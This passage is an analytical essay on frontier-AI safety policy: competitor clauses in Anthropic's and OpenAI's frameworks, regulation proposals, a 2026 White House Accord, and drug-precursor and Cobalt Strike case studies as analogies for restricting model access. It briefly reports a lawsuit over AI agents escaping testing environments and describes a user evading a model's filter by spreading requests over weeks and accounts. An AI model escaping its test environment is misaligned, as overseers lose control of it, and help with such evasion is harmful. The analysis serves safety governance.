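In the first version of its policy, in 2023, Anthropic promised to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger (GovAI, *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*). Anthropic replaced this promise in February 2026, arguing that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. The revised policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

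Anthropic still promises to delay development of a highly capable model if it has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have one. The delay lasts until Anthropic has a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead. This matches the race models, in which a developer far ahead of its rivals can take more safety precautions. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other situations, but does not commit to doing so.

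If Anthropic judges the risk from the industry's models to be high and goes ahead partly because rivals pose similar risks, it must explain its reasoning in a risk report. The report has to compare Anthropic's models and safeguards with those of competitors and describe the benefits of continuing and what Anthropic has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. These disclosures would make a weak excuse easier to spot, though most of the evidence about Anthropic's own position would come from Anthropic.

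OpenAI's clause about rivals lets it lower its own requirements in an area if another developer releases a system with High or Critical capability in that area and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm the facts. The change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and OpenAI must publicly acknowledge that it is making the change. It must also keep its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer" and release evidence that they are.

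The first condition is stricter than it looks. Suppose 100 attackers each try both companies' models, and OpenAI's safeguards stop 95 of them while the rival's stop 40. If the two sets of safeguards fail independently, 62 attackers get help from at least one model. If OpenAI relaxes its safeguards until they stop only 50, they are still more protective than the rival's, but 80 attackers now get help. The relaxation is harmless only if OpenAI's relaxed safeguards would still stop everyone the rival's stop, so that 60 attackers get help both before and after. OpenAI would therefore need to know how far the two companies' failures overlap, and a rival is unlikely to provide the data.

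If every developer adopted OpenAI's clause, none could deliberately set its safeguards below those of the least careful developer, but all could lower theirs towards that level. The clause might also discourage carelessness. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms keep to a safe pace partly because each expects the others to speed up if it does. A rival that valued its lead might keep its safeguards if it knew that dropping them would lead OpenAI to relax its own and release products faster. That prospect would not influence a developer that was already far behind on safety and had little to lose.

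The two companies deal with uncertainty in opposite ways. OpenAI's safeguards stay in place if it cannot confirm that a rival is less careful, while Anthropic's promise to delay does not apply if it cannot establish that it is well ahead. Anthropic therefore has more room to continue when competition is close, and a company that wants to keep going has little incentive to look for proof that it is well ahead.

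Google DeepMind made a related reservation in the February 2025 version of its framework, noting that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. None of these companies assumes that its rivals will be careful, and each has left itself a way to respond if they are not. Part of each company's plan therefore depends on what its rivals do.

### Governments as attackers and regulators

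Anthropic's policy treats governments as the strongest attackers. A state that stole a model's weights could remove the model's safeguards and use it for weapons or surveillance. Anthropic recommends that developers base their security on the strongest plausible attackers that are not bound by a credible safety regime. It adds that parties to such a regime would not have to be treated as threats to each other's models.

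This exception depends heavily on what counts as "credible". The Soviet Union was a party to the Biological Weapons Convention while it ran the largest biological weapons programme in the world. A developer that relaxed its security because a foreign government had signed an agreement would repeat the mistake of trusting a signature, unless inspectors could detect cheating.

A government can be a customer that wants fewer restrictions, as the Pentagon was, but it can also be a regulator. Anthropic (2026) proposed in June that governments require large developers to test for biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks and for the automation of research, publish a safety framework, and report serious incidents within 15 days. Independent evaluators would examine the developers' models and publish reviews. Fines would grow with repeated violations and with the company's global revenue. The law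 would protect employees who reported dangers in good faith.

Anthropic also assumes that companies will try to get round such rules, perhaps by looking for the least demanding evaluator. It suggests that officials rate evaluators on the rigour of their reasoning and assign highly rated ones to companies at random. It would require developers to test their defences against their own staff as well as outsiders. Evaluators would have to meet strict security standards, since they may have access to models without the usual safeguards.

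Anthropic also does not assume that the regulator will be fair. Its suggested limits include requiring the agency to ask a court to impose a penalty, allowing it to act only on a fixed list of violations, and barring it from favouring or punishing a company for reasons unrelated to its models. Anthropic published these proposals a few months after the Pentagon had designated it a supply-chain risk. The limits would protect a company from political retaliation, but they could also slow an agency that had good reason to act quickly. Anthropic allows for temporary orders or faster court cases when a catastrophe seems imminent.

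The proposal would cover only developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ computing operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. These thresholds spare small companies the paperwork, but they also exempt a small company that finds a cheap way to build a dangerous model. Attackers whom the large companies turn away would have good reason to use that model. Anthropic acknowledges that training a dangerous model may come to require less computing power, and suggests that a threshold based on capability might then make sense.

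OpenAI has asked for rules that bind its competitors too. In a statement on AI policy, it promised to work with other laboratories on shared standards "with or without government support", and to advocate international agreement on when development should slow or stop. Its October paper, *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, proposed combining joint action by the laboratories with government measures that change their incentives and help them monitor one another. Government involvement may also solve a legal problem, because competitors who agree to hold back their products risk breaking antitrust law, and that risk is much lower when the law imposes the limit on all of them.

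### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads or senior executives of six companies signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the term Trump prefers to "artificial intelligence". The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker NVIDIA. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of checks for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

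| Layer | Who is responsible | Task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Teams that build and run the models | Monitor capabilities, alignment and risks from cyber, biological and chemical misuse, and prevent unintended hacking |
| 2 | A separate internal team | Check that the controls work and that staff fix problems |
| 3 | An independent outside auditor or evaluator | Assess whether the controls work |
| 4 | An independent committee of the board | Oversee the other three and make sure that the company fixes problems |

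The layers allow for staff making mistakes or overlooking a problem. An engineer who wants to ignore a failed test would have to get past an internal checker and an auditor, and directors would hear about it from more than one source. At Uber, somebody in the second or fourth layer might have questioned the decision to put one operator in each car. But all four layers depend on the company. If its owners want to release a model early, they can choose a lenient auditor or friendly directors, and the Accord gives no public agency the power to stop them.

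The Accord creates no new regulatory requirements and so no new legal penalties. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the terms similarly and adds that the companies were to press ahead. In Gan's race model, safety audits without a limit on speed lower the risk but leave every laboratory with the same reason to hurry. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and accepted that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense.

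Companies that break a voluntary promise may still be liable for the consequences under existing law. EconoTimes reported that California sued OpenAI in November over at least 80 incidents in which its agents escaped from testing environments. The state wants a court to order safeguards. Such a lawsuit can be brought against a company that ignored its own auditors, but only after something has gone wrong.

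### Risks that the plans leave to others

The clearest explanation of what a developer leaves out comes from Google DeepMind. In April 2025 its researchers published *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a long technical plan that divides the risks from advanced AI into four kinds:

| Kind of risk | What happens | Treatment in the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | A user instructs the AI to cause harm, against the developer's intent | A main subject |
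| Misalignment | The AI knowingly does something its developer did not intend | A main subject |
| Mistakes | The AI causes harm without realising it | Left to ordinary safety engineering |
| Structural risks | Harm arises from the interaction of many people, organisations or AI systems, with no single one at fault | Left to institutions and rules |

The researchers expected standard practices such as testing and gradual release to deal with most mistakes. They left out structural risks because these involve no hostile user to block and no misaligned system to correct, so a developer's technical tools can do little about them. This division of labour is reasonable, but it becomes a problem if nobody else addresses the structural risks or if structural pressure weakens the technical work. For example, a race can lead a company to shorten the tests that are supposed to catch mistakes.

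The definition of misuse also leaves out a developer that deliberately uses its own model to gain power, because it covers only users who act against the developer's intent. The harm would not be misalignment either, since the model would be doing what its developer wanted. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung propose testing for misuse by designers, which would cover this case.

The same plan explains well why AI might upset the balance that has kept most misuse in check. Few people who wanted to cause mass harm have had the ability, and those few faced a good chance of being caught. AI can give its users expert knowledge and something like a large workforce, so more people are able to do serious damage. It can also help them avoid detection, and it changes faster than institutions can adapt their defences. Someone who wants power has also always needed to persuade or force other people to help.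 AI that does the work of soldiers, officials or programmers removes the need for helpers who might refuse. Köbis and colleagues found a small version of this effect when AI agents followed dishonest instructions that many human agents would not follow.

Developers' frameworks also concentrate on the largest disasters. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A bombing that killed 200 people would not qualify, although it would count as a major attack in Casper's study. OpenAI's framework tracks only dangers that are "net new", meaning people could not have caused them in the same way with the tools of 2021. People could plan bombings in 2021, so this test excludes most conventional terrorism even when a chatbot makes it easier.

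Boko Haram has reportedly used AI, and American government investigators obtained attack plans from four leading chatbots, which suggests that this kind of help is already available. OpenAI can reply that it has other rules for smaller harms, including refusals and bans on misuse, and that a framework covering too many subjects would neglect the worst ones. Past attacks partly support that reply, since a few very large ones may cause most of the deaths. But companies make their most specific public commitments in these frameworks, so their promises about other harms are weaker. In 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework for similar reasons, and it now deals with political manipulation through its usage rules and investigations.

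Research has a similar slant. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), Ilan Strauss and three co-authors examined 9,439 papers on generative AI that five leading companies and six American universities produced between January 2020 and March 2025, and identified 1,178 on safety and reliability. The companies increasingly studied alignment and testing before release, and gave less attention to problems that emerge in use, such as bias. Strauss and his co-authors found large gaps in research on medicine, finance, misinformation and features that persuade or addict people.

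Counting papers understates what companies know, because much of their work on deployed systems is confidential. Anthropic's misuse investigations, for instance, would add little to the count. But outsiders can check only what companies publish, and if researchers mostly publish about models before release, they will know less about the people who use them afterwards.

### A method that includes people

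Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), a method of analysing safety that starts from the whole system. It came out of work on aircraft, spacecraft and similar systems. Its premise is that many accidents happen without any part breaking, because the people and machines that control a process give the wrong orders or lack the information to give the right ones. Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology argued in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) that engineers should apply the same thinking to AI, because its harms often arise from how software, users and organisations interact.

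A hypothetical company sells an AI assistant to chemistry laboratories. One customer, who has a real account at a small laboratory, wants to make a poison and spreads his questions over several weeks. A manager at the company has promised a large client a new version by Friday.

The analysts first name the losses they want to prevent, in this case a poisoning and the loss of useful work by honest chemists. They then describe the hazards, the conditions that could lead to those losses. The main hazard is that the assistant gives detailed help to someone who intends harm.

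Next they draw a diagram of who controls what. The manager approves new versions, a filter blocks dangerous requests, and a reviewer can suspend accounts. Information flows back to each of them. The reviewer sees conversations the filter flagged, while the manager sees sales and a weekly count of complaints about wrongful refusals.

In the third step the analysts take each order in the diagram and ask how it could be unsafe. STPA uses four standard possibilities:

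| How an order can be unsafe | Reviewer suspends an account | Manager approves a new version |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody gives it when it is needed | The poisoner keeps his account because each question looks harmless alone | A version that repairs a known weakness waits for weeks |
| Somebody gives it when it is unsafe or unjustified | An honest chemist loses access | The new version goes out with a faulty filter |
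| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The poisoner already has the last answer | Approval comes before the test results |
| It ends too soon or lasts too long | The suspension expires and the poisoner returns | A temporary exemption for the large client becomes permanent |

The last step is to find out why a sensible person might do these things. Suppose that during a trial of a new version of the filter, complaints about wrongful refusals fall from 50 a week to 20, but the filter lets through 30 of 200 dangerous test requests, up from four with the old version. The test results go to a safety team that reports after the launch, so the manager sees only the drop in complaints and concludes that the filter has improved. The poisoner can add to the pressure to relax the filter by posing as an honest chemist and complaining about every refusal.

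The company could therefore block the release until the test results are in, and have someone who does not report to the manager decide on the filter. It could show the manager how many dangerous requests get through alongside the number of complaints, and let the reviewer see all the questions from one account together. These changes would help even if the company never identified the poisoner or found a more virtuous manager.

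The method could also have exposed the problem with the reinforced cockpit door. Analysts who use it routinely ask what happens when somebody gives an order that should not be given, or keeps it in force too long. Asking this about the switch that locks the door would lead them to consider a pilot who keeps the other pilot out. This is easy to see after the crash, and analysts in 2002 might have dismissed the possibility as too unlikely.

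STPA is little help with that judgement because it does not estimate probabilities. The table doesn't show whether one customer in a thousand is a poisoner or one in ten million, so the company would still need something like the risk chain to decide how many honest chemists it is willing to inconvenience. Hostile users also adapt to the controls. Once the reviewer can see all the questions from one account, the poisoner may split them among several accounts. Leveson and a colleague adapted the method to security, but analysts would still have to repeat their work as attackers changed tactics, and they can only examine the orders and information flows they thought to include in their diagram.

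Competition is even harder to control. The manager's deadline may exist because a rival is about to launch a similar product. The analysts can add the rival to the diagram as a source of pressure, but the company cannot give the rival orders, so they can only make the company's own launch harder to rush. A regulator could control both companies, but the analysts would then need a larger diagram that includes the regulator's own motives and blind spots.

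The company's owners pose a similar difficulty because they commission the analysis, set its scope and decide which changes to fund. If they want the Friday launch as much as the manager does, they can accept every finding and still delay the changes until after the launch.

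## Field studies of restrictions on access

AI developers increasingly plan to give only approved users access to their models' most dangerous abilities. Whether this prevents harm depends on how people without access respond. Governments and companies have made other useful products harder to misuse, and researchers have studied the effects, most thoroughly for drugs.

### The methamphetamine shortage of 1995

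Illegal producers of methamphetamine, a synthetic stimulant, need ephedrine or pseudoephedrine, which are also ingredients in cold medicines. Making these precursor chemicals takes a large industrial plant. Relatively few companies do it, so governments can hope to cut off the supply.

In mid-1995 the US government acted against suppliers whose precursors were reaching illegal laboratories. Dobkin and Nicosia (2009), in *The War on Drugs*, found that the price of methamphetamine tripled and its purity fell from 90 per cent to 20 per cent. Amphetamine-related hospital admissions halved, and methamphetamine use among people under arrest fell by 55 per cent. They found no evidence of a substantial fall in property or violent crime.

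The market price returned to its old level within four months, and purity, hospital admissions and arrests nearly returned to theirs within eighteen. The delay was still valuable. If admissions halved at once and then rose steadily back to their old level over 18 months, the action prevented about as many admissions as would normally occur in four and a half months.

Other precursor controls have had mixed results. Giommoni, Stuart Jepsen and Murray (2025), in *Does Regulating Drug Precursors Affect Illicit Drug Markets?*, reviewed 26 studies of 37 measures and judged 14 of the measures effective. The successful measures removed an ingredient that producers needed. The failures targeted chemicals that producers did not use, affected only small operations, or left other sources open. The count is rough. For example, the review counts the 1995 closure of a supplier and a federal law of the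 same year as separate successes, although studies of each found that purity fell by about 70 percentage points and may have measured the same shortage.

Restrictions typically affected methamphetamine for between four months and two years, but a 2006 US rule on a chemical used to process cocaine seems to have worked for at least seven years. Giommoni and colleagues suggest that methamphetamine producers can change ingredients or move more easily than cocaine producers can. They also want stronger evidence for such a large effect, and propose that researchers look for shortages in other countries. Cocaine everywhere comes from South America, so a real shortage should have appeared outside the US too.

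### Production that moved

Between 2004 and 2006, 35 US states restricted sales of cold medicines containing methamphetamine precursors. Shops had to limit purchases and keep the products out of customers' reach, and most states also required buyers to show identification. Because the laws began at different times, *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?* (Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg, 2013) could compare states that had a law with states that did not yet have one.

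The laws reduced the number of methamphetamine laboratories by 36 per cent. They mainly affected small laboratories, so domestic production fell less, by about 25 per cent. But the researchers found no increase in price and no change in drug arrests or in workplace and hospital drug test results. People could apparently buy methamphetamine from elsewhere, and imports from Mexico were rising. A later study in Giommoni's review estimated that the controls more than doubled the cost of producing the drug in the United States, but that imports offset 62 to 83 per cent of the effect on its price.

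The laws reduced the harm from making methamphetamine at home, in laboratories that are dangerous and leave toxic waste, but had no visible effect on the harm from using the drug. They also made extra work for shops, and everyone with a cold had to put up with the restrictions. Whether the laws were worthwhile depends on which harm they were meant to reduce.

Earlier federal rules had failed because producers switched each time to whatever form of the precursors remained unregulated. The first rules covered bulk powder but not tablets, and later ones covered tablets but exempted those in blister packs.

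Restrictions can also change who supplies a market. The Czech methamphetamine market consisted mainly of small producers before the country tightened its precursor rules in 2009. *The Identification of Precursor Regulation Impact on the Methamphetamine Market* found that arrests and poisonings did not fall after the change, but organised crime and foreign nationals became more involved. Rules that stop small producers may therefore leave more of the market to organised crime.

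Dobkin and colleagues warn against expecting an ordinary restriction to work like the 1995 action, which caused one of the largest and most sudden drug shortages in any developed country in 40 years. A modest restriction may mainly affect people who are least addicted and least involved in crime.

### OxyContin and heroin

The prescription painkiller OxyContin releases a large dose of the opioid oxycodone over 12 hours. People misused the original version by crushing it to get the whole dose at once. In August 2010 the manufacturer, Purdue Pharma, replaced it with a pill that was much harder to crush. This safeguard was unusually well targeted, because patients who swallowed the pill whole got the same pain relief as before.

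Misuse of OxyContin fell by about 40 per cent between 2010 and 2014. Over the same period, deaths involving heroin rose from 1.0 to 3.4 per 100,000 people. The timing suggests that people switched drugs, but many other things also changed, including state rules on prescribing.

*Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes* (Alpert, Powell and Pacula, 2018) compares states to separate the new pill's effect from other causes. The share of people misusing OxyContin before 2010 ranged from 0.26 per cent in Illinois to 1.15 per cent in Rhode Island, and the new pill should have had the largest effect where misuse was most common. Suppose heroin deaths rise from 1 to 4 per 100,000 in a state with a lot of misuse and from 1 to 2 in a state with little. The researchers would attribute a rise of 1 in each state to national causes and the additional 2 in the first state to the new pill.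 This is correct only if heroin deaths would have risen by the same amount in both states without the new pill.

Before 2010, heroin deaths were almost unrelated to OxyContin misuse. By 2013, each additional percentage point of earlier misuse was associated with at least 2.2 more heroin deaths per 100,000 people. The difference in earlier misuse between Rhode Island and Illinois corresponds to about two extra deaths per 100,000 in Rhode Island, twice the national heroin death rate in 2010. Earlier misuse of painkillers in general did not predict the rise, which suggests the cause was specific to OxyContin. Alpert and colleagues estimate that the new pill may explain as much as 80 per cent of the national increase in heroin deaths up to 2013. They found no effect on total overdose deaths.

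Evans, Lieber and Power (2018), in *How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic*, reached a similar result using a different method. They searched monthly national data for when the trend in heroin deaths changed, and found that it changed in September 2010, the month after the reformulation. They also divided the states into four groups by whether heroin deaths and oxycodone use had been above or below the median. The trend changed most in states above the median on both, where people had more reason to look for a substitute and could find heroin more easily. For each opioid death that the new pill prevented, there seems to have been one additional heroin death.

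A little arithmetic helps to explain how a safeguard can work and save nobody. Suppose a restriction makes some people give up a product, a share *r* of them switch to a substitute, and the substitute is *h* times as dangerous. The harm from this group then falls by the fraction

1 − *rh*

If half the people who give up a restricted product switch to something twice as dangerous, *rh* is 1 and the restriction achieves nothing. If the substitute is three times as dangerous, harm among them rises by half. In a small survey of OxyContin users in treatment, about two thirds of those who had given up the drug said they had moved to heroin. If they were typical, heroin would cancel the benefit if it were only about one and a half times as deadly as OxyContin.

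Some researchers doubt that the new pill was the main cause. Lundstrom, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing the effects of decreasing prescription opioid shipments*, studied 9,419 opioid deaths in West Virginia, where most of the opioid tablets shipped there were not OxyContin. They found that the shift from prescription to illegal opioids fitted the decline in all tablet shipments, which began in 2011, better than it fitted the new pill. They also cite Zhang and Guth, who found that most people who had misused OxyContin switched to generic oxycodone, and that deaths from illegal opioids began rising nearly two years after the new pill came out.

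The West Virginia result is weaker evidence about the whole country, because it comes from one state and the difference in fit was small. On either account, many people who could no longer get the legal drug they wanted turned to a more dangerous illegal one.

The longer-term results look worse. NBER's *The Enduring Impacts of OxyContin Reformulation* (2020) summarises work by Powell and Pacula that followed the states until 2017. By then, total overdose deaths had risen more in states where OxyContin misuse had been common. Heroin deaths rose first, followed from about 2013 by deaths from fentanyl and other synthetic opioids. Powell and Pacula infer that the new pill helped illegal markets in those states to expand and later sell other drugs. If they are right, the restriction first shifted harm from OxyContin to other drugs and then increased the total harm.

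Giommoni and colleagues, by contrast, found no evidence that precursor controls made people switch to other drugs. This may be because heroin is a closer substitute for oxycodone than any common drug is for methamphetamine. Precursor controls also raised the price of a drug that was already illegal, so they did not push users from a legal market into an illegal one.

### A security tool that criminals copied

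A case from computer security is closer to AI. Cobalt Strike, a program developed in 2012, imitates an attacker so that companies can test their defences. Its sellers vetted buyers, but criminals obtained older versions from illegal marketplaces. In 2021 attackers used an unauthorised copy against Ireland's public health service, and by the time they demanded a ransom they controlled more than 80 per cent of its IT system, according to Microsoft. TechTarget reports that Microsoft linked the types of ransomware associated with such copies to more than 68 attacks on healthcare organisations in over 19 countries.

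Vetting could not control the copies already in circulation, so Cobalt Strike's owner, Fortra, worked with Microsoft and a health-sector security group to disrupt the computers that criminals used to run them. In 2023 they obtained a court order to seize internet domains connected with criminal use (SANS, *Microsoft, Health-ISAC, and Fortra Aim to Thwart Misuse of Cobalt Strike*, 2023). Two years later, Fortra said that the number of unauthorised copies in use had fallen by 80 per cent (The Record, *Malicious use of Cobalt Strike down 80% after crackdown, Fortra says*).

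This is a large fall, but Fortra's figure covers only the copies that investigators observed, and some criminals may have hidden theirs better. It also does not show how many attacks the campaign prevented. If 1,000 criminals use the tool and 800 give it up, but 600 of those switch to another program that works as well, the number of equipped attackers falls by 20 per cent instead of 80. Fortra's figure does not show how many switched. To find out, somebody would have to count other attack tools over the same two years, or compare victims' losses before and after the campaign.

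The campaign does show that a company can still act after its product leaks, as long as the criminals depend on internet addresses that a court can take away. Someone who runs a stolen program entirely on a private computer is much harder to stop.

### Restricted access to AI models

Anthropic applied similar vetting to Claude Mythos Preview, which it released to a restricted group in April 2026. It still limits access to its Mythos models this way, and OpenAI's framework allows similar limits. These programmes let verified professionals do legitimate work that a public model might refuse, such as testing a hospital's computers for weaknesses.

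The evidence that restricting access reduces harm is thin. Mythos hardly appears in Anthropic's misuse cases, but criminals who cannot use it would not show up there. Some of the misuse also moved, as Zhipu and the platform that served the chikungunya researchers both switched to other companies' models. A better test would follow similar groups of users who gain access at different times, as Dobkin and colleagues did with the states. It would also have to track people who were refused access, which requires data from several competing companies.

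The formula for switching suggests that restriction is most likely to help when *h* is low. In Anthropic's drone simulations, the open-weight model Kimi K3 hit the target only about 8 per cent as often as Claude Opus 5. If hits are a fair measure of danger, *h* is 0.08, and restricting Claude would remove 92 per cent of this danger even if every user switched to Kimi. Kimi was nearly as good as Claude at working out where somebody lives, so *h* is close to 1 for that ability and a restriction would mostly inconvenience people. A developer could restrict the first ability and leave the second more open, but it would have to repeat the comparison for each new open-weight model.

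Access restrictions shut out some people who mean no harm. A programme that approves organisations will favour large companies and well-known laboratories over independent researchers, students and small clinics. It may also shut out whole countries. This can weaken defence as well as research, since the organisations that find it hardest to qualify may also have the weakest security. Restricting only the riskiest abilities would shut out fewer people than restricting the whole model.

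Tying each ability to a verified identity, as Anthropic has proposed for advanced biology, would allow that. A vaccine researcher could get detailed help with viruses but not with breaking into computers, and everyone else could still ask ordinary questions about both. A single identity would also make it harder to spread a suspicious project over several accounts. But companies would have to share records to notice a project spread over several developers' models, and those records would be a target for thieves, the kind Narayanan and Kapoor warned about.

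In 2005, Queensland, Australia, introduced Project STOP, an electronic system that recorded pharmacies' sales of pseudoephedrine, which is used to make methamphetamine. After 90 per cent of pharmacies had joined, the police found more illegal laboratories. The records may have helped them, or there may have been more laboratories to find. Another study of the project detected no significant change in arrests for producing methamphetamine, although arrests for supplying it rose. Shared records may therefore be more useful for catching offenders than for reducing overall misuse.

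### A leak or a dishonest user

The damage from a leak depends on what leaks. A developer can close an approved customer's account once it notices that someone has stolen the password. But someone who steals the model's weights has a private copy that no one can switch off. The same was true of old versions of Cobalt Strike, but those relied on domains that a court could seize, and a stolen model doesn't need any. The thief could also sell copies. One theft of the weights could therefore undo years of careful vetting, at least until the stolen model became outdated.

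A dishonest user who passes verification can get access without stealing it. If the approved version has fewer safeguards, this person gets the best available help while appearing to do normal work. The risk grows with the number of people who have access. If one professional in 10,000 would misuse it, a programme that admits 500 people has about a 5 per cent chance of including at least one such person, and a programme that admits 10,000 has a 63 per cent chance. The number of users is easy to overlook when a programme approves organisations, because 50 companies with 200 users each amount to 10,000 people.

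Verification still has advantages over open access, since it keeps out people who cannot pass the check and gives investigators a name if something goes wrong. Fear of being identified may deter a fraudster but not the people Bostrom worried about, so the most dangerous abilities also need limits on verified users, such as approval by a second person.

### What drug markets can and cannot show about catastrophe

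Drug users buy repeatedly, and many are addicted, so suppliers have a strong financial reason to find a way around any restriction. Very few people want to cause a mass killing, so they offer suppliers no comparable market. A restriction on a rare weapon ingredient might therefore remain effective for longer than one on a methamphetamine ingredient. This is less reassuring for AI, because millions of legitimate customers want capable models, and their demand pays for the development of substitutes that an attacker can also use.

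AI is harder to control than chemicals because model weights can be copied. Drug producers need more precursors once they use up a diverted shipment, but stolen weights never run out. On this point, the experience with Cobalt Strike, which can also be copied, is a better guide than any drug study.

Hospital admissions that a shortage prevents this year remain prevented even if the market recovers next year. But delaying a single catastrophe by 18 months prevents it only if something else changes in the meantime: the attacker gives up, the police make an arrest, or defenders use the time to repair software or prepare vaccines. Giving defenders early access could therefore be as important as keeping attackers out, but only if defenders act on what they find.

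A single attacker can be enough to cause a catastrophe, but an imperfect restriction still helps if attackers are few or unlikely to succeed. Suppose 100 people would attempt an attack and a restriction stops 80 of them. If each has a 5 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one successful attack falls only from over 99 per cent to 64 per cent. If each has a one in 1,000 chance, it falls from about 10 per cent to 2 per cent, almost in proportion to the number of people stopped. An imperfect restriction can therefore remove much of the risk of the rare disasters that worry developers most, provided that the people who get through are not the most capable ones, a condition that the Czech experience gives reason to doubt.

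It would also be very hard to tell whether such a barrier was working. Researchers could date the turn to heroin to a single month because there were thousands of overdose deaths a year, but catastrophic attacks would be much rarer. If one happened every 50 years on average, and a restriction cut the rate to one every 100 years, the chance of ten years without an attack would rise from about 82 per cent to about 90 per cent. Ten years without an attack would therefore be almost no evidence that the restriction had helped.

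Researchers will therefore have to rely on earlier signs, as drug researchers do when they track price and purity. They could monitor what criminals pay for stolen access to a restricted model, how often refused users appear on other services, and how far the best unrestricted model lags behind. A high price for stolen accounts would suggest that the restriction is keeping people out and that they have no good substitute. A low price would be harder to interpret, because it could mean that access leaks easily or that few criminals want it.
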